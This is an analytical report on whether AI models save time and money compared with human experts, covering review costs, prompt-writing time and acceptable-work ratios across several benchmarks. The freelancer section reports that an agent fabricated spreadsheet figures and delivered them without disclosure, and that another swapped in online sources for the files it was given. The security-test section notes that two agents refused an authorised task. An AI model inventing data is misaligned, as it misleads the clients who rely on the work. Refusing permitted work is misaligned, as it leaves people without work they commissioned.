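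OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) replaced the company's own win rate with a score from Artificial Analysis that compares models with each other. Its cost and time estimates for GPT-5.6 come from simulations and also compare it with other models. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI estimated about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. These numbers help customers choose between models, but they don't include how long a human would take.

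### Independent runs

Artificial Analysis has each model do the GDPval tasks with a web browser and a command line, then compares the results in blind pairs. Each model gets an Elo rating, and the gap between two models' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866, and the reference model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had 1,600. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means Opus would win about 82% of their comparisons.

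Artificial Analysis also publishes each model's average cost per task, but no human cost or time. Dividing GDPval's human cost of $361 by those costs would give up-to-date ratios, but would combine OpenAI's human figure with model costs from a different scaffold. The cheapest model's cost rounds to $0.00, and a cost under half a cent would give a ratio above 72,000, regardless of the quality of the work.

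The nearest independent evidence on running time comes from a different test, AA-Briefcase, a set of office tasks from realistic projects lasting several weeks. Artificial Analysis (2026) estimated that GPT-5.5 took an average of about 11 minutes per task at its "xhigh" effort setting, Claude Opus 4.8 about 23 minutes, and Claude Fable 5 28.5 minutes. Fable 5 produced about 139,000 output tokens per task at 91 tokens a second, so generating text took more than 25 of its 28.5 minutes. Across models, running tools took only about 12% of the time, so the number of tokens, the number of steps and the speed of the model matter much more.

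If the models took as long on GDPval tasks as on AA-Briefcase tasks, their direct time ratios would be about 37 for GPT-5.5, 18 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 14 for Claude Fable 5, all between GPT-5.2's 11 and GPT-5's 90. AA-Briefcase tasks are probably longer than most GDPval tasks, so the actual ratios could well be higher.

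## What checking and redoing the model's work does to the ratio

GPT-5's direct time ratio of 90 counts only the 4.5 minutes the model runs. An employer also needs someone to check the work and redo it when it isn't good enough. When Patwardhan and colleagues added both steps to their GDPval analysis, GPT-5's time ratio fell to between 1.1 and 1.4 and its cost ratio to between 1.2 and 1.6. They calculated these ratios with formulas and did not time experts working this way.

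The formulas use four quantities:

- *H*, the time an expert needs to do the task alone: 404 minutes, or $361
- *R*, the time an expert needs to review a deliverable: 109 minutes, or $86
- *M*, the model's running time or cost: 4.5 minutes, or $0.76, for GPT-5
- *w*, the model's win rate, used as the chance that the expert accepts its work: 39% for GPT-5

### Trying once

In the simplest case, the expert runs the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task from scratch if the work falls short. Every task takes *M* + *R*, and a share 1 − *w* of tasks take another *H*:

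expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

For GPT-5, this is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. Dividing 404 by 360 gives a time ratio of 1.12. The same sum in dollars comes to $307, for a cost ratio of 1.18.

Redoing failed work takes 246 of the 360 minutes and reviewing takes 109, so the model's own speed barely matters. If GPT-5 responded instantly but its win rate stayed the same, the time ratio would rise only to 1.14.

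### Trying repeatedly

The expert could also run the model again instead of redoing the task. The first attempt always happens, a second happens with probability 1 − *w*, a third with probability (1 − *w*)², and so on. These probabilities add up to 1/*w*, the average number of attempts before the expert accepts one. If the expert never gives up:

expected time = (*M* + *R*) / *w*

GPT-5 needs an average of 2.6 attempts at 113.5 minutes each, or 291 minutes in total, so the time ratio is 1.39. The published cost ratio is 1.63.

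| Model | Win rate | Direct time ratio | Time, one try | Time, repeated tries | Direct cost ratio | Cost, one try | Cost, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

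Accounting for review reverses the order of the models. GPT-4o has the highest direct ratios but the lowest review-adjusted ones. An expert who kept retrying GPT-4o would need eight attempts on average and spend about 880 minutes, mostly reading bad work, on a task that takes 404 minutes by hand.

### Break-even and ceiling

Trying the model takes *M* + *R* in time or money and has a chance *w* of saving *H*. It produces a net saving on average when *w* × *H* is greater than *M* + *R*, so the break-even win rate is (*M* + *R*) / *H*. With GPT-5's running time and cost, the break-even rate is 28% for time (113.5 / 404) and 24% for cost.

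The threshold is the same for one try or many, because each try has the same chance of success and takes the same time and money. Retrying raises the ratio for models above the threshold, such as GPT-5, and lowers it for models below, which is why GPT-4o's time ratio drops from 0.87 to 0.46. o4-mini is just above the threshold for time, so it saves almost no time.

Even a perfect, instant model would leave the review to be done, so the time ratio could not exceed 404 / 109, or 3.7, and the cost ratio could not exceed 361 / 86, or 4.2. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, compares this limit to Amdahl's law, the principle in computing that the part of a job that cannot be sped up limits the speed of the whole. Raising these limits would require faster review, since a better model can only bring the ratios closer to them.

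### GPT-5.2

OpenAI published no review-adjusted ratios for GPT-5.2, but its other figures can be used in the same formulas. OpenAI claims that the model was more than 11 times as fast as the experts and cost less than 1% as much, which puts it at no more than 37 minutes and $3.61 per task. The calculation below uses those upper limits and keeps review at 109 minutes and $86.

| Share of work accepted | Time, one try | Time, repeated tries | Cost, one try | Cost, repeated tries |
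|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70.9% (wins and ties) | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 49.8% (clear wins only) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

GPT-5.2's review-adjusted ratios are higher than GPT-5's if ties count as acceptable, even though GPT-5.2 may have run eight times as long. Its time ratios would rise to 1.8 and 2.6 if the expert did other work while the model ran. GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate of 84.9% would give time ratios of at most 2.4 and 3.1, even if the model took no time to run.

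### Whether ties count

Despite the paper's definition, *w* almost certainly includes ties. GPT-5's *w* is 39.0%, and OpenAI later reported a win-or-tie rate of 38.8% for it. o3's *w* is 35.2%, compared with 34.1% in the OpenAI chart reproduced in TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*. That chart includes ties, since its 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1 is the share that OpenAI describes as wins and ties together. If *w* counted only clear wins, it could not be higher than the win-or-tie rate on the same comparisons. The small gaps may come from slightly different sets of gradings.

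Including ties is reasonable, because an expert would normally accept work as good as their own. It makes little difference for GPT-5, whose time ratios would be 1.08 and 1.26 if only clear wins counted. It matters much more for GPT-5.2, which tied in about one in five comparisons.

### Work that lost but was usable

The formulas assume that the expert throws away all work that loses the comparison and starts again. But a grader who prefers the human's version may still think the model's is good enough to use. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables:

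| Rating | Share |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic: harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis | about 3% |
| Bad: not fit for use | about 26% |
| Acceptable but subpar | about 48% |
| Better than the human's work after all | about 23% |

(The 48% is what remains after the published shares.)

About 71% of the losing work was therefore usable. If an expert accepted all the usable work, 18% of GPT-5's deliverables would need replacing. With one try, the time ratio would be 2.2 and the cost ratio 2.4. With repeated tries, the time ratio would be 2.9 and the cost ratio 3.4.

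Those figures are probably too high. The experts rechecked only GPT-5's losses, and rechecking its wins would have overturned some of those too. Accepting subpar work also means that the model's work no longer matches the human's in quality.

Repairing the work may also be quicker than redoing it. *ACEM* (2026), a method for estimating the cost of software projects that use AI agents, multiplies the chance that a reviewer rejects the work by the average effort of fixing it. Applying this to GPT-5 with one try gives:

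| Cost of a fix, as a share of a full redo | Time ratio |
|---|---|
| 100% (GDPval's assumption) | 1.12 |
| 50% | 1.7 |
| 25% | 2.3 |
| 0% | 3.6 |

Lijo treats the top and bottom rows as the limits of what GDPval's data can support. Patwardhan and colleagues' headline estimate is at the lower limit. Adding a full redo to the review time also counts some work twice, because the expert has already read the request and the source files during the 109-minute review. *Joules-to-GDP* includes that reading in the time an expert takes to do the task alone.

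The true ratio could still be lower than 1.12 if an employer accepts less of the model's work than GDPval's graders preferred. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six current models on tasks from her employer, the research institute Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. If an employer accepted 20% of GPT-5's work, the model's time ratio would be 0.93.

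### Differences between tasks

The formulas use one average win rate and one average task length, but models' win rates in GDPval fall as tasks get longer, so redoing the tasks a model loses takes longer than the averages suggest. In an invented example, half the tasks take 120 minutes and the model wins 48% of them, while the other half take 688 minutes and it wins 30%. The averages are still 404 minutes and 39%, but the time ratio with one try is 1.05 instead of 1.12.

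Differences between tasks reduce the savings from retrying even more. The formula for repeated tries assumes that a second attempt at a task is as likely to succeed as the first attempt at any task. But a model that failed because it can't read a certain type of drawing will probably fail again. Suppose GPT-5 had a 58% chance on half the tasks and a 20% chance on the rest. The average would still be 39%, but the time ratio for an expert who kept retrying until the model succeeded would fall from 1.39 to 1.06.

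Patwardhan and colleagues think their formula underrates the model, because an expert would improve the instructions after each failure and get faster at reviewing. The effect could be large. If every review after the first took half as long, GPT-5's time ratio with repeated tries would be about 2.0. GDPval sampled each model three times per task, so its data could at least show how strongly each model's failures cluster on the same tasks.

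### Review of the human's work

GDPval counts review time for the model but not for the human, even though a supervisor often checks an expert's work too. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this. If a supervisor spent 109 minutes reviewing every human deliverable, a task would take 513 minutes without the model and 426 minutes with one try of GPT-5. The time ratio would rise from 1.12 to 1.20, and the ceiling from 3.7 to 4.7.

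The change is modest for GPT-5 because the expert still redoes most of the tasks, and the supervisor has to check those as well. With GPT-5.2's win-or-tie rate, the time ratio with one try would rise from 1.5 to 1.7.

### How long review takes

OpenAI measured the 109 minutes during grading, which differs slightly from ordinary review. It timed graders the first time they graded a given task, when they had to read the request and files and rank at least two deliverables. Checking a single deliverable could be quicker. On the other hand, the graders could see a human expert's version next to the model's, which makes mistakes easier to spot, while an ordinary reviewer has nothing to compare the work with.

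Patwardhan and colleagues also use the same 109 minutes of checking for every model. Lijo argues that better work shortens checking only slightly. In his model of review, an error takes a certain time to find on average, and a sensible reviewer's checking time depends on the logarithm of the AI's error rate. If an error takes five minutes to find, cutting the error rate tenfold saves only about 11.5 minutes of checking. Going from GPT-5's 61% failure rate to GPT-5.2's 29% would save less than four minutes.

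A small medical study, *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), found no time saving. Three physicians reviewed AI drafts of reports on 24 cases and rated the drafts 4.86 on a ten-point scale where 5 meant their own usual standard. Review took as long as before because the physicians were responsible for the reports and had to check everything.

The sources and confidence levels an AI provides with its work may matter more. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI tools in regulated firms, finds that people have to review 100% of a plain tool's output because nothing indicates which parts are safe to skip. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share fell to 49%, and errors stayed within the set tolerance in 17 of 20 configurations. Having the tool also check its own work reduced the share to 44%, but took 2.3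 times as long and pushed errors past the tolerance. If GDPval's reviewers could safely leave half the work unchecked, the ceiling on the time ratio would double to about 7.4.

Few studies from 2026 measure how long experts take to review whole deliverables. The closest is *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of scientific papers, an average of 9.5 minutes per criticism, including writing feedback. At that pace, GDPval's 109-minute review time would cover about 11 criticisms.

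Other evidence relies on estimates. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) assumes that each of 53 items produced by AI agents takes three working days to review, or about 160 days in total, and says this is more likely too low than too high. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) compares median agent running times of 7 to 12 minutes with an estimated 2 to 12 hours for auditors, which implies direct time ratios of roughly 10 to 100. The comparison leaves out senior review and corrections, and the paper warns that the figures don't establish equivalent savings in practice.

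Surveys suggest that review takes up much of the time AI saves, though respondents estimated their own hours:

- According to Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI*, the software company Foxit found that executives thought AI saved them 4.6 hours a week but spent 4 hours 20 minutes checking its output. Other users saved 3.6 hours and spent 3 hours 50 minutes checking, a net loss of 14 minutes.
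- Accounting Today's *37% of AI time savings eroded by need to review and revise* reports a smaller loss, as its title says. GDPval's formula implies that GPT-5 loses 89% of its direct time saving with one try.
- Fortune (2026) reports that 77% of employees in a survey by GoTo and Workplace Intelligence said AI-generated work takes longer to review than human work.

The surveys cover all uses of AI, including emails and quick questions, so they don't directly test GDPval's 109 minutes. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 239 software developers which parts of code review take the most time. Their priorities differed for AI-written code, with written feedback ranking lower, but rankings can't show whether total time went up.

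### AI reviewers

If a second AI model did the checking, review time could fall a lot. *FinancialAuditBench* had ten models try to find and correct errors in 45 completed audit documents. Every model raised the average score, but some documents got worse, so a human would still have to check the result.

Lijo tested how an AI reviewer decides what to check. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short financial briefs drafted by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and 30% of the drafts contained a planted wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true error rate, no wrong figures got through. When the instructions gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. This was a small experiment with a single reviewer model, but a firm that overestimates its AI drafter could similarly get lower review costs and a better ratio while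 letting more errors through.

### Errors that get past review

GDPval's formulas assume that reviewers catch every unacceptable deliverable, but in the GoTo survey, 43% of employees said they had used AI content that they suspected was poor or wrong. Patwardhan and colleagues note that the GDPval analysis also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

About 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables were catastrophic, or 1.8% of all its deliverables. Trying GPT-5 once saves $54 per task, reducing the cost from $361 to $307, so one expensive mistake can cancel out the savings from hundreds of tasks.

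In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI agents on tax work, a client who had moved out of her condo asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly answered that with either date she would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But it didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale were delayed.

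If she missed the deadline and paid 15% tax on a $250,000 gain, she would lose $37,500, as much as GPT-5 saves on about 690 tasks. GPT-5 would produce about 13 catastrophic deliverables over that many tasks. If reviewers caught 12 of them and the last one cost $37,500, the savings would be gone. Many catastrophic errors, such as insulting a customer, would cost less, and a wrong diagnosis could cost far more.

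Human experts make expensive mistakes too, so a fair ratio would count only the extra errors that come with using the model. Lijo proposes dividing the time saved per task by the number of extra errors per task, which gives the correction time per error at which the tool stops being worthwhile. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks, it is worthwhile only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to correct.

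He applies this to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026), who gave consultants a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60.0% were right. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but gave about 25 more wrong answers per 100. Using GPT-4 was therefore worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than 47 minutes to fix, which is longer than the whole task took without AI.

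## The time it takes to write the assignment

Most evaluations give the model a finished assignment, and their cost and time ratios exclude the time someone spent writing it. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* In all three, the model works from a single fixed prompt, while people at work often go back and forth over what the client wants.

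Preparing a prompt can take a lot of work. At least three people reviewed each GDPval task, and one of them had to confirm that another member of the occupation could complete it with the information provided. Patwardhan and colleagues count none of that time in their ratios.

Even studies of people working with AI tend to supply the task description. In *CollabSkill*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paired 93 workers with AI agents on tasks from GDPval and two similar collections. The workers wrote about four prompts per session but started from a ready-made description of the task.

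### The building-engineering pilot

*Buildrix* records how long the assignments took to write, which few evaluations do. Engineers submitted projects they had already completed, such as forecasting a building's occupancy for the next day. Each engineer supplied the finished work, the hours it had taken, and a request written as if for a colleague.

An AI model then checked the request on seven points, including the goal, the input data, the deliverables and the scoring. It asked the engineer questions until every point was clear, then combined the answers into a structured request. Six models, among them Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did eight of these projects at three effort settings. With the structured requests, the results were:

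| | Engineers | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score out of 100 | 84 | 78 |
| Share that met every passing threshold | 100% | 79% |
| Time per project | 8 to 160 hours | 9.3 minutes on average |
| Model cost per run | n/a | $0.58 on average |

The direct time ratio is therefore about 52 for an eight-hour project and 1,030 for a 160-hour one.

The sample has only eight projects, and five come from the same branch of building engineering. The engineers reported their own hours. Their success rate is 100% because the developers accepted a project only if the engineer's own result passed.

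The agents' and engineers' scores are closer than they would be under a different scoring rule. On two projects, the developers set the passing thresholds close to the engineers' results, so the engineers scored only 27 and 56. On the other six, the engineers averaged about 98. Agents matched or beat the engineer on three projects, including both of the low-scoring ones.

### First requests and structured requests

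Seven of the projects had both a first request and a structured one. Across 125 matched pairs of runs, the mean score rose from 27 with the first request to 75 with the structured one, and the success rate rose from 5% to 76%. Every model improved, with gains ranging from 33 points for Opus 5.5 to 62 for Claude Haiku 5.5. The wording of the request mattered more than the choice of model, as the best and worst models were only 18 points apart with structured requests.

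Much of this gap comes from the form of the deliverable. An AI grader attributed 101 of the 120 failures on first requests to unclear requirements. In most of those runs the engineering was reasonable, but the scoring program couldn't check the result, for example because the agent had delivered one combined file instead of seven daily ones. On a project to collect weather data, all nine Claude runs found the right data but failed because the request hadn't asked for coordinate columns. A colleague might have added them in a few minutes. The 5% success rate probably understates how useful the agents' work was.

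A complete request took a median of 65 minutes of the engineer's time (range 18 to 133) and 16 rounds of questions. An ordinary employer might need less time, because about 30% of the 361 questions concerned the 100-point scoring rubric, which few managers would write before delegating a job.

The figure could also be too low for new work. The engineers had already finished their projects, so they knew what a good result looked like and which data it required. Seven of the eight projects came from people who described themselves as agent builders, and they are probably better than most at writing requests.

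### The ratio with the request included

Adding the median writing time of 65 minutes to the agent's 9.3 minutes gives a total of about 74 minutes. This reduces the time ratio by a factor of eight, from 52 to 6.5 for the eight-hour project and from 1,030 to 129 for the 160-hour one. The table shows how much the ratio depends on the writing time.

| Time spent on the request | Time ratio, 8-hour project | Time ratio, 160-hour project |
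|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 52 | 1,030 |
| 18 minutes (shortest) | 18 | 350 |
| 65 minutes (median) | 6.5 | 129 |
| 133 minutes (longest) | 3.4 | 67 |

Longer projects may need longer requests, so the ratios in the right-hand column are probably too high in the first two rows that count writing time. A faster model would hardly help, because with a 65-minute request, even an agent that finished instantly would raise the eight-hour ratio only from 6.5 to 7.4.

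Counting the writing time reduces the cost ratio more than the time ratio. At GDPval's average wage of about $54 an hour, 65 minutes of writing costs $58.50, roughly 100 times as much as the agent's run. Including that cost would lower the cost ratio for the eight-hour project from about 745 to 7.3. These figures exclude review and the one run in five that failed.

However, a firm that does the same kind of eight-hour job ten times could reuse the request and spread the 65 minutes over all ten jobs, which would bring the time ratio back up to about 30.

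METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) compares the time seven METR staff members spent using Claude Code, a coding agent, to an AI model's estimate of how long an experienced engineer would have needed without it. It measures the staff's time by counting the ten-minute blocks in which they typed at least one message, so the total includes writing requests and corrections but misses long stretches of silent reading.

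The resulting time ratios ranged from about 1.5 to 13. METR calls them a soft upper bound, partly because the AI's estimates were usually longer than people's own, and partly because staff gave the agent some jobs they would otherwise have skipped. The person with the highest ratio ran more than two agents at once on average.

### When a shorter prompt is enough

To test the effect of putting less work into the request, Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length on average. They removed details such as where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Expert graders found that GPT-5 did worse on the shortened prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier version of the public tasks, so its win rates are not comparable with the 39% in the ratio analysis.

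In GDPval's formula for trying the model once, each percentage point of win rate saves the expert about four minutes, which is 1% of the 404 minutes a task takes by hand. A more detailed prompt is therefore worth writing only if it raises the win rate by at least one point for every four extra minutes of writing. GPT-5 saves about 44 minutes per task with one try, so a prompt that took longer than that to write would cancel the saving.

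*Management as AI superpower*, a post by a business-school professor in the newsletter One Useful Thing, estimates that GPT-5.2 would save an expert about three hours on a seven-hour task, assuming a 72% success rate and an hour of checking. Those assumptions alone would save four hours, so the estimate seems to include about an hour for writing the prompt and waiting.

Other experiments suggest that the cost of a vague request depends on what is missing. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, 48 computer tasks with some of the information vague or missing:

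- Without a clear goal, agents completed the task 57 percentage points less often. Some had stopped to ask a question, which nobody answered.
- Without clear rules about what they were allowed to do, agents completed the task almost as often as before, but kept to the rules 73 points less often.

Unclear rules could be the worse problem for a reviewer, because the work looks finished.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed information from prompts that models could handle when complete, then let agents ask a simulated user for it. On one set of tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three tries on every complete prompt, but on only 38.7% of prompts missing two pieces of information. This rose to 80.6% when it could ask the user. The drop is partly due to selection, since half the altered prompts in this set were ones on which agents had always failed.

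Coding may need less explanation. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a study of five coding tasks, found that cutting the full specification to a bare user story (a short statement of what a user wants) raised the agent's cost by 29.7% but made no measurable difference to how often it solved the task. One likely reason is that the existing code already contains much of the information a specification would give. On a run costing $0.58, the increase is 17 cents, or about 11 seconds of an engineer's time at $54 an hour, so the short version is much cheaper once the time spent writing is counted.

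Participants in *Exploring the Challenges and Opportunities of AI-assisted Codebase Generation* (2025) spent an average of 1 minute 36 seconds on prompts for short coding tasks and 2 minutes 30 seconds on those for long ones. Including that time would barely change a ratio if users wrote only one prompt, but they often have to correct and redirect the agent later. In a survey for *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), engineers gave 67 substantive answers about where they had lost time when using coding agents. Of these answers, 21% mentioned prompting, managing context or steering, and 18% mentioned checking the output.

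The amount of back-and-forth also varies widely between users. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (Imai, İnan and Alikhani, 2026) measured it by counting the text a user wrote plus half the text the AI wrote, since reading is faster than writing. Among travel-planning sessions that produced equally good plans, the total ranged from 854 to 60,324 tokens, a 70-fold difference. In the more productive sessions, the agent asked its questions earlier and the user spent less effort on corrections.

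### Briefing a colleague

A manager also has to explain a job to an employee, and human baselines usually leave that time out too. One Useful Thing gives examples of such instructions that long predate AI, such as film directors' shot lists and the US Marines' five-paragraph orders. GDPval's graders rated 89% of its prompts as well specified, meaning they closely matched the clarity and detail people expect at work. If an employer would write the same request either way, it seems fair to leave the writing time out of both the AI and human totals.

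It is fair to leave the time spent writing the request out of both sides, but doing so still inflates a direct ratio. The table below adds a 65-minute request first to the model's side only, assuming the expert would have done the job without a written request, and then to both sides, assuming the employer would have delegated the job anyway. The 65 minutes comes from the engineering pilot, so the GDPval row is only an illustration.

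| Time ratio | Request not counted | Counted for the model only | Counted for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-hour engineering project | 52 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| 160-hour engineering project | 1,030 | 129 | 130 |
| GDPval task, one try of GPT-5 with review | 1.12 | 0.95 | 1.10 |

An extra hour to write the assignment adds little to an engineer's eight-hour day, but it is seven times as long as the agent's run. Counting the hour for both therefore leaves the direct ratio almost as low as counting it for the model alone. The review-adjusted ratio hardly changes when both sides include the hour, because the two totals were already similar. The hour affects that ratio mainly for experts who would otherwise have done the work themselves. In this example, they would lose time by using GPT-5.

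A colleague may also need a shorter request than an agent does, because they know the firm's usual formats and can ask when something is missing. Agents can ask too, but they rarely do. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for different kinds of users, the users left some of their requirements unstated. On tasks that involved finding information, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of cases. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out and 53% about one the user had already stated.

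The engineering pilot can't show how large this advantage is, because each engineer's result came from their own project. A direct test would give the first requests to other engineers and record how long they took, including time spent asking questions. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI can build AI agents, comes closer. Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours, and could question a simulated business user, so their job included finding out the requirements. But they could also use Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, so their results are not a baseline for people working without AI.

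## Ratios when only acceptable work counts

A direct ratio counts a failed piece of work the same as a good one. To correct for this, researchers can divide each side's total cost by its number of acceptable results and take the ratio of the two figures. They can also calculate what a client would pay to complete every task, using the agent's work where it is acceptable and a person's work everywhere else. Both methods require judging the results as well as pricing them, which four studies from 2025 and 2026 did.

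### Freelancers and agents on 16 tasks

Wang and colleagues, of Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, had paid 48 Upwork freelancers to do a set of tasks, and gave the same tasks to four agents: OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a commercial agent called Manus, and the open-source scaffold OpenHands with either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. The tasks included checking expense claims, analysing stock data and designing a company web page. Programs checked the results at several points in each task.

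The direct cost ratios of 26 and 10 for the two OpenHands agents include tasks the agents failed, and their success rates were 32.5–49.5% lower than the freelancers'. At the wide end of that gap, an agent succeeds about half as often as a freelancer, so counting only successes would roughly halve the ratios, to about 13 and 5. If the gap is in percentage points, the ratios would be lower still.

A client who needs every task done also has to pay a person for the ones the agent fails. Suppose the cheaper agent succeeds on 40% of tasks (an invented figure) and the client can identify its failures at no cost. The client pays $0.94 per task for the agent and $24.79 for a freelancer on each of the 60% it fails, an average of $15.81 per task. Using the freelancer for every task would cost 1.6 times as much. For the other agent, at $2.39 a task and the same success rate, the ratio is 1.4.

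At this point the agent's price has little effect on the ratio. If an agent does a share *p* of equally priced tasks acceptably and experts do the rest, the ratio for the whole batch can't exceed 1 / (1 − *p*), even if the agent is free. The limit is 1.7 when *p* is 40%, and a ratio of 10 would require *p* to be at least 90%. This is GDPval's formula for trying the model once, with the costs of the model and of review set to zero.

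Wang and colleagues found a time ratio of 8.8 across all tasks and 8.5 on the tasks that both the agents and the humans completed, so removing failures made almost no difference. Excluding failed tasks shows how fast an agent is when it succeeds. It leaves out the time lost when the agent fails, so it can't show how much time a client would save overall.

Some of the failures would be hard for a client to notice. In one task, an agent had to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read the images, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet without mentioning this. In another, an agent had trouble reading the company reports it had been given and searched for reports online instead. A client who accepted the invented expenses would count that run as a success at a cost ratio of 10 or more.

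Work that passed the checks could also differ in quality. Two out of three freelancers who built the company web page made it work on phones and tablets, while every agent's version suited only laptops.

The freelancers could use any software, and 24.5% of their workflows involved AI tools, so the human baseline includes some AI use. Most of those workers used AI for a single step, which sped up their work by 24.3%. The others had AI do the whole task and were 17.7% slower than people who used none, partly because they had to check and debug the result. That slowdown is weak evidence because it comes from only about three workflows. The two effects nearly cancel out, so if all the freelancers had worked without AI, their average time would have been about 3.5% longer and the time ratio about 8.8 instead of 8.5.

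An agent can complete some tasks it would fail alone if a person does part of the work. Manus got stuck on one data analysis task because it couldn't navigate the file system. When a person collected the files first, the agent finished the analysis correctly, and the whole task went 68.7% faster than when a person did it alone. If "faster" again means less time, the time ratio was 3.2. This is a single example, but the total includes the person's time, which is rare in this literature.

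### A live security test

In penetration testing, an organisation pays specialists to look for weaknesses in its computer systems. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, had ten specialists and several AI agents test the same university network of about 8,000 machines. One agent was ARTEMIS, the researchers' own scaffold, in which a supervising model assigns work to other models running in parallel. The researchers tried one version that used only GPT-5 and another that mixed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

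The researchers scored each valid finding for technical difficulty and severity. The mixed version of ARTEMIS ranked above nine of the ten specialists, and the GPT-5 version ranked above five.

| | ARTEMIS, mixed models | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | Specialists (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 95.2 | 53.2 | 61.2 |
| Valid findings / submitted | 9 / 11 | 6 / 11 | 6.9 / 7.1 |
| Cost per hour | $59 | $18 | $60 |
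| Cost ratio per hour | 1.0 | 3.3 | |
| Cost ratio per point of score | 1.6 | 2.9 | |

The specialists' $60 an hour is based on the average US salary for the job, $125,034 a year. The last row assumes that everyone worked for ten hours, the period that counted towards the score, and that ARTEMIS's costs were spread evenly over its 16-hour run.

The second place and the $18 an hour in the abstract belong to different versions. The version that beat nine specialists cost about as much per hour as a specialist. The $18 version did slightly worse than the average specialist, and nearly half of its submissions were wrong. Its hourly cost doesn't include paying someone to separate the real findings from the false alarms.

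The agents' hourly cost doesn't include supervision either. A member of the research team watched the agents the whole time and could stop them, because a mistake on a live network can do damage. Paying that person $30 an hour, half a specialist's wage, would lower the hourly ratios from 1.0 and 3.3 to 0.67 and 1.2. These lower ratios are probably underestimates, because a company might have one person watch several agents or accept more risk than a university would.

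The human price could also be too low. Lin and colleagues paid each participant a flat $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work, or at most $200 an hour. Against that fee, the cost ratios for ten hours of ARTEMIS would be 3.4 and 11. A firm would compare the agent with a salary if it employs its own testers and with a fee if it hires them for a single job.

The scaffold affected how much acceptable work the same model produced. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in OpenAI's coding agent Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent, a scaffold for security research. Codex stopped in under 20 minutes, which would have given it a very high direct time ratio, but it beat only two of the ten specialists. Three other agents found nothing, two of them because they refused the task.

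Ten specialists and two ARTEMIS runs are too few for statistical tests, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. The best specialist had also prepared a good deal before the official start. The specialists had ten hours of active work over four days, while a normal test takes one to two weeks. The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed activity that they would usually have blocked. Eight of the ten specialists found a serious weakness that ARTEMIS missed because it couldn't operate a graphical interface.

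The researchers designed both ARTEMIS and the scoring, but the ranking doesn't depend much on how they weighted severity and difficulty. The mixed version would have come second if scored on severity alone and third on difficulty alone.

### The Remote Labor Index

ARTEMIS's developers set their own standard for a valid finding. For freelance work, a more natural standard is whether the client would have accepted the result. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects that professionals had completed, mostly for paying clients on Upwork. The projects include 3D models, architectural plans, animated videos, audio editing and data dashboards. Each one has a brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable.

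The professionals reported how long the work had taken and either what they had earned or what they thought a fair price would be. The average project cost $633 and took 28.9 hours, or about $22 an hour. The medians were much lower, $200 and 11.5 hours, because a few large projects account for much of the $143,991 total. The prices are probably somewhat low, because they are not adjusted for inflation and most of the projects with a known date were up to five years old.

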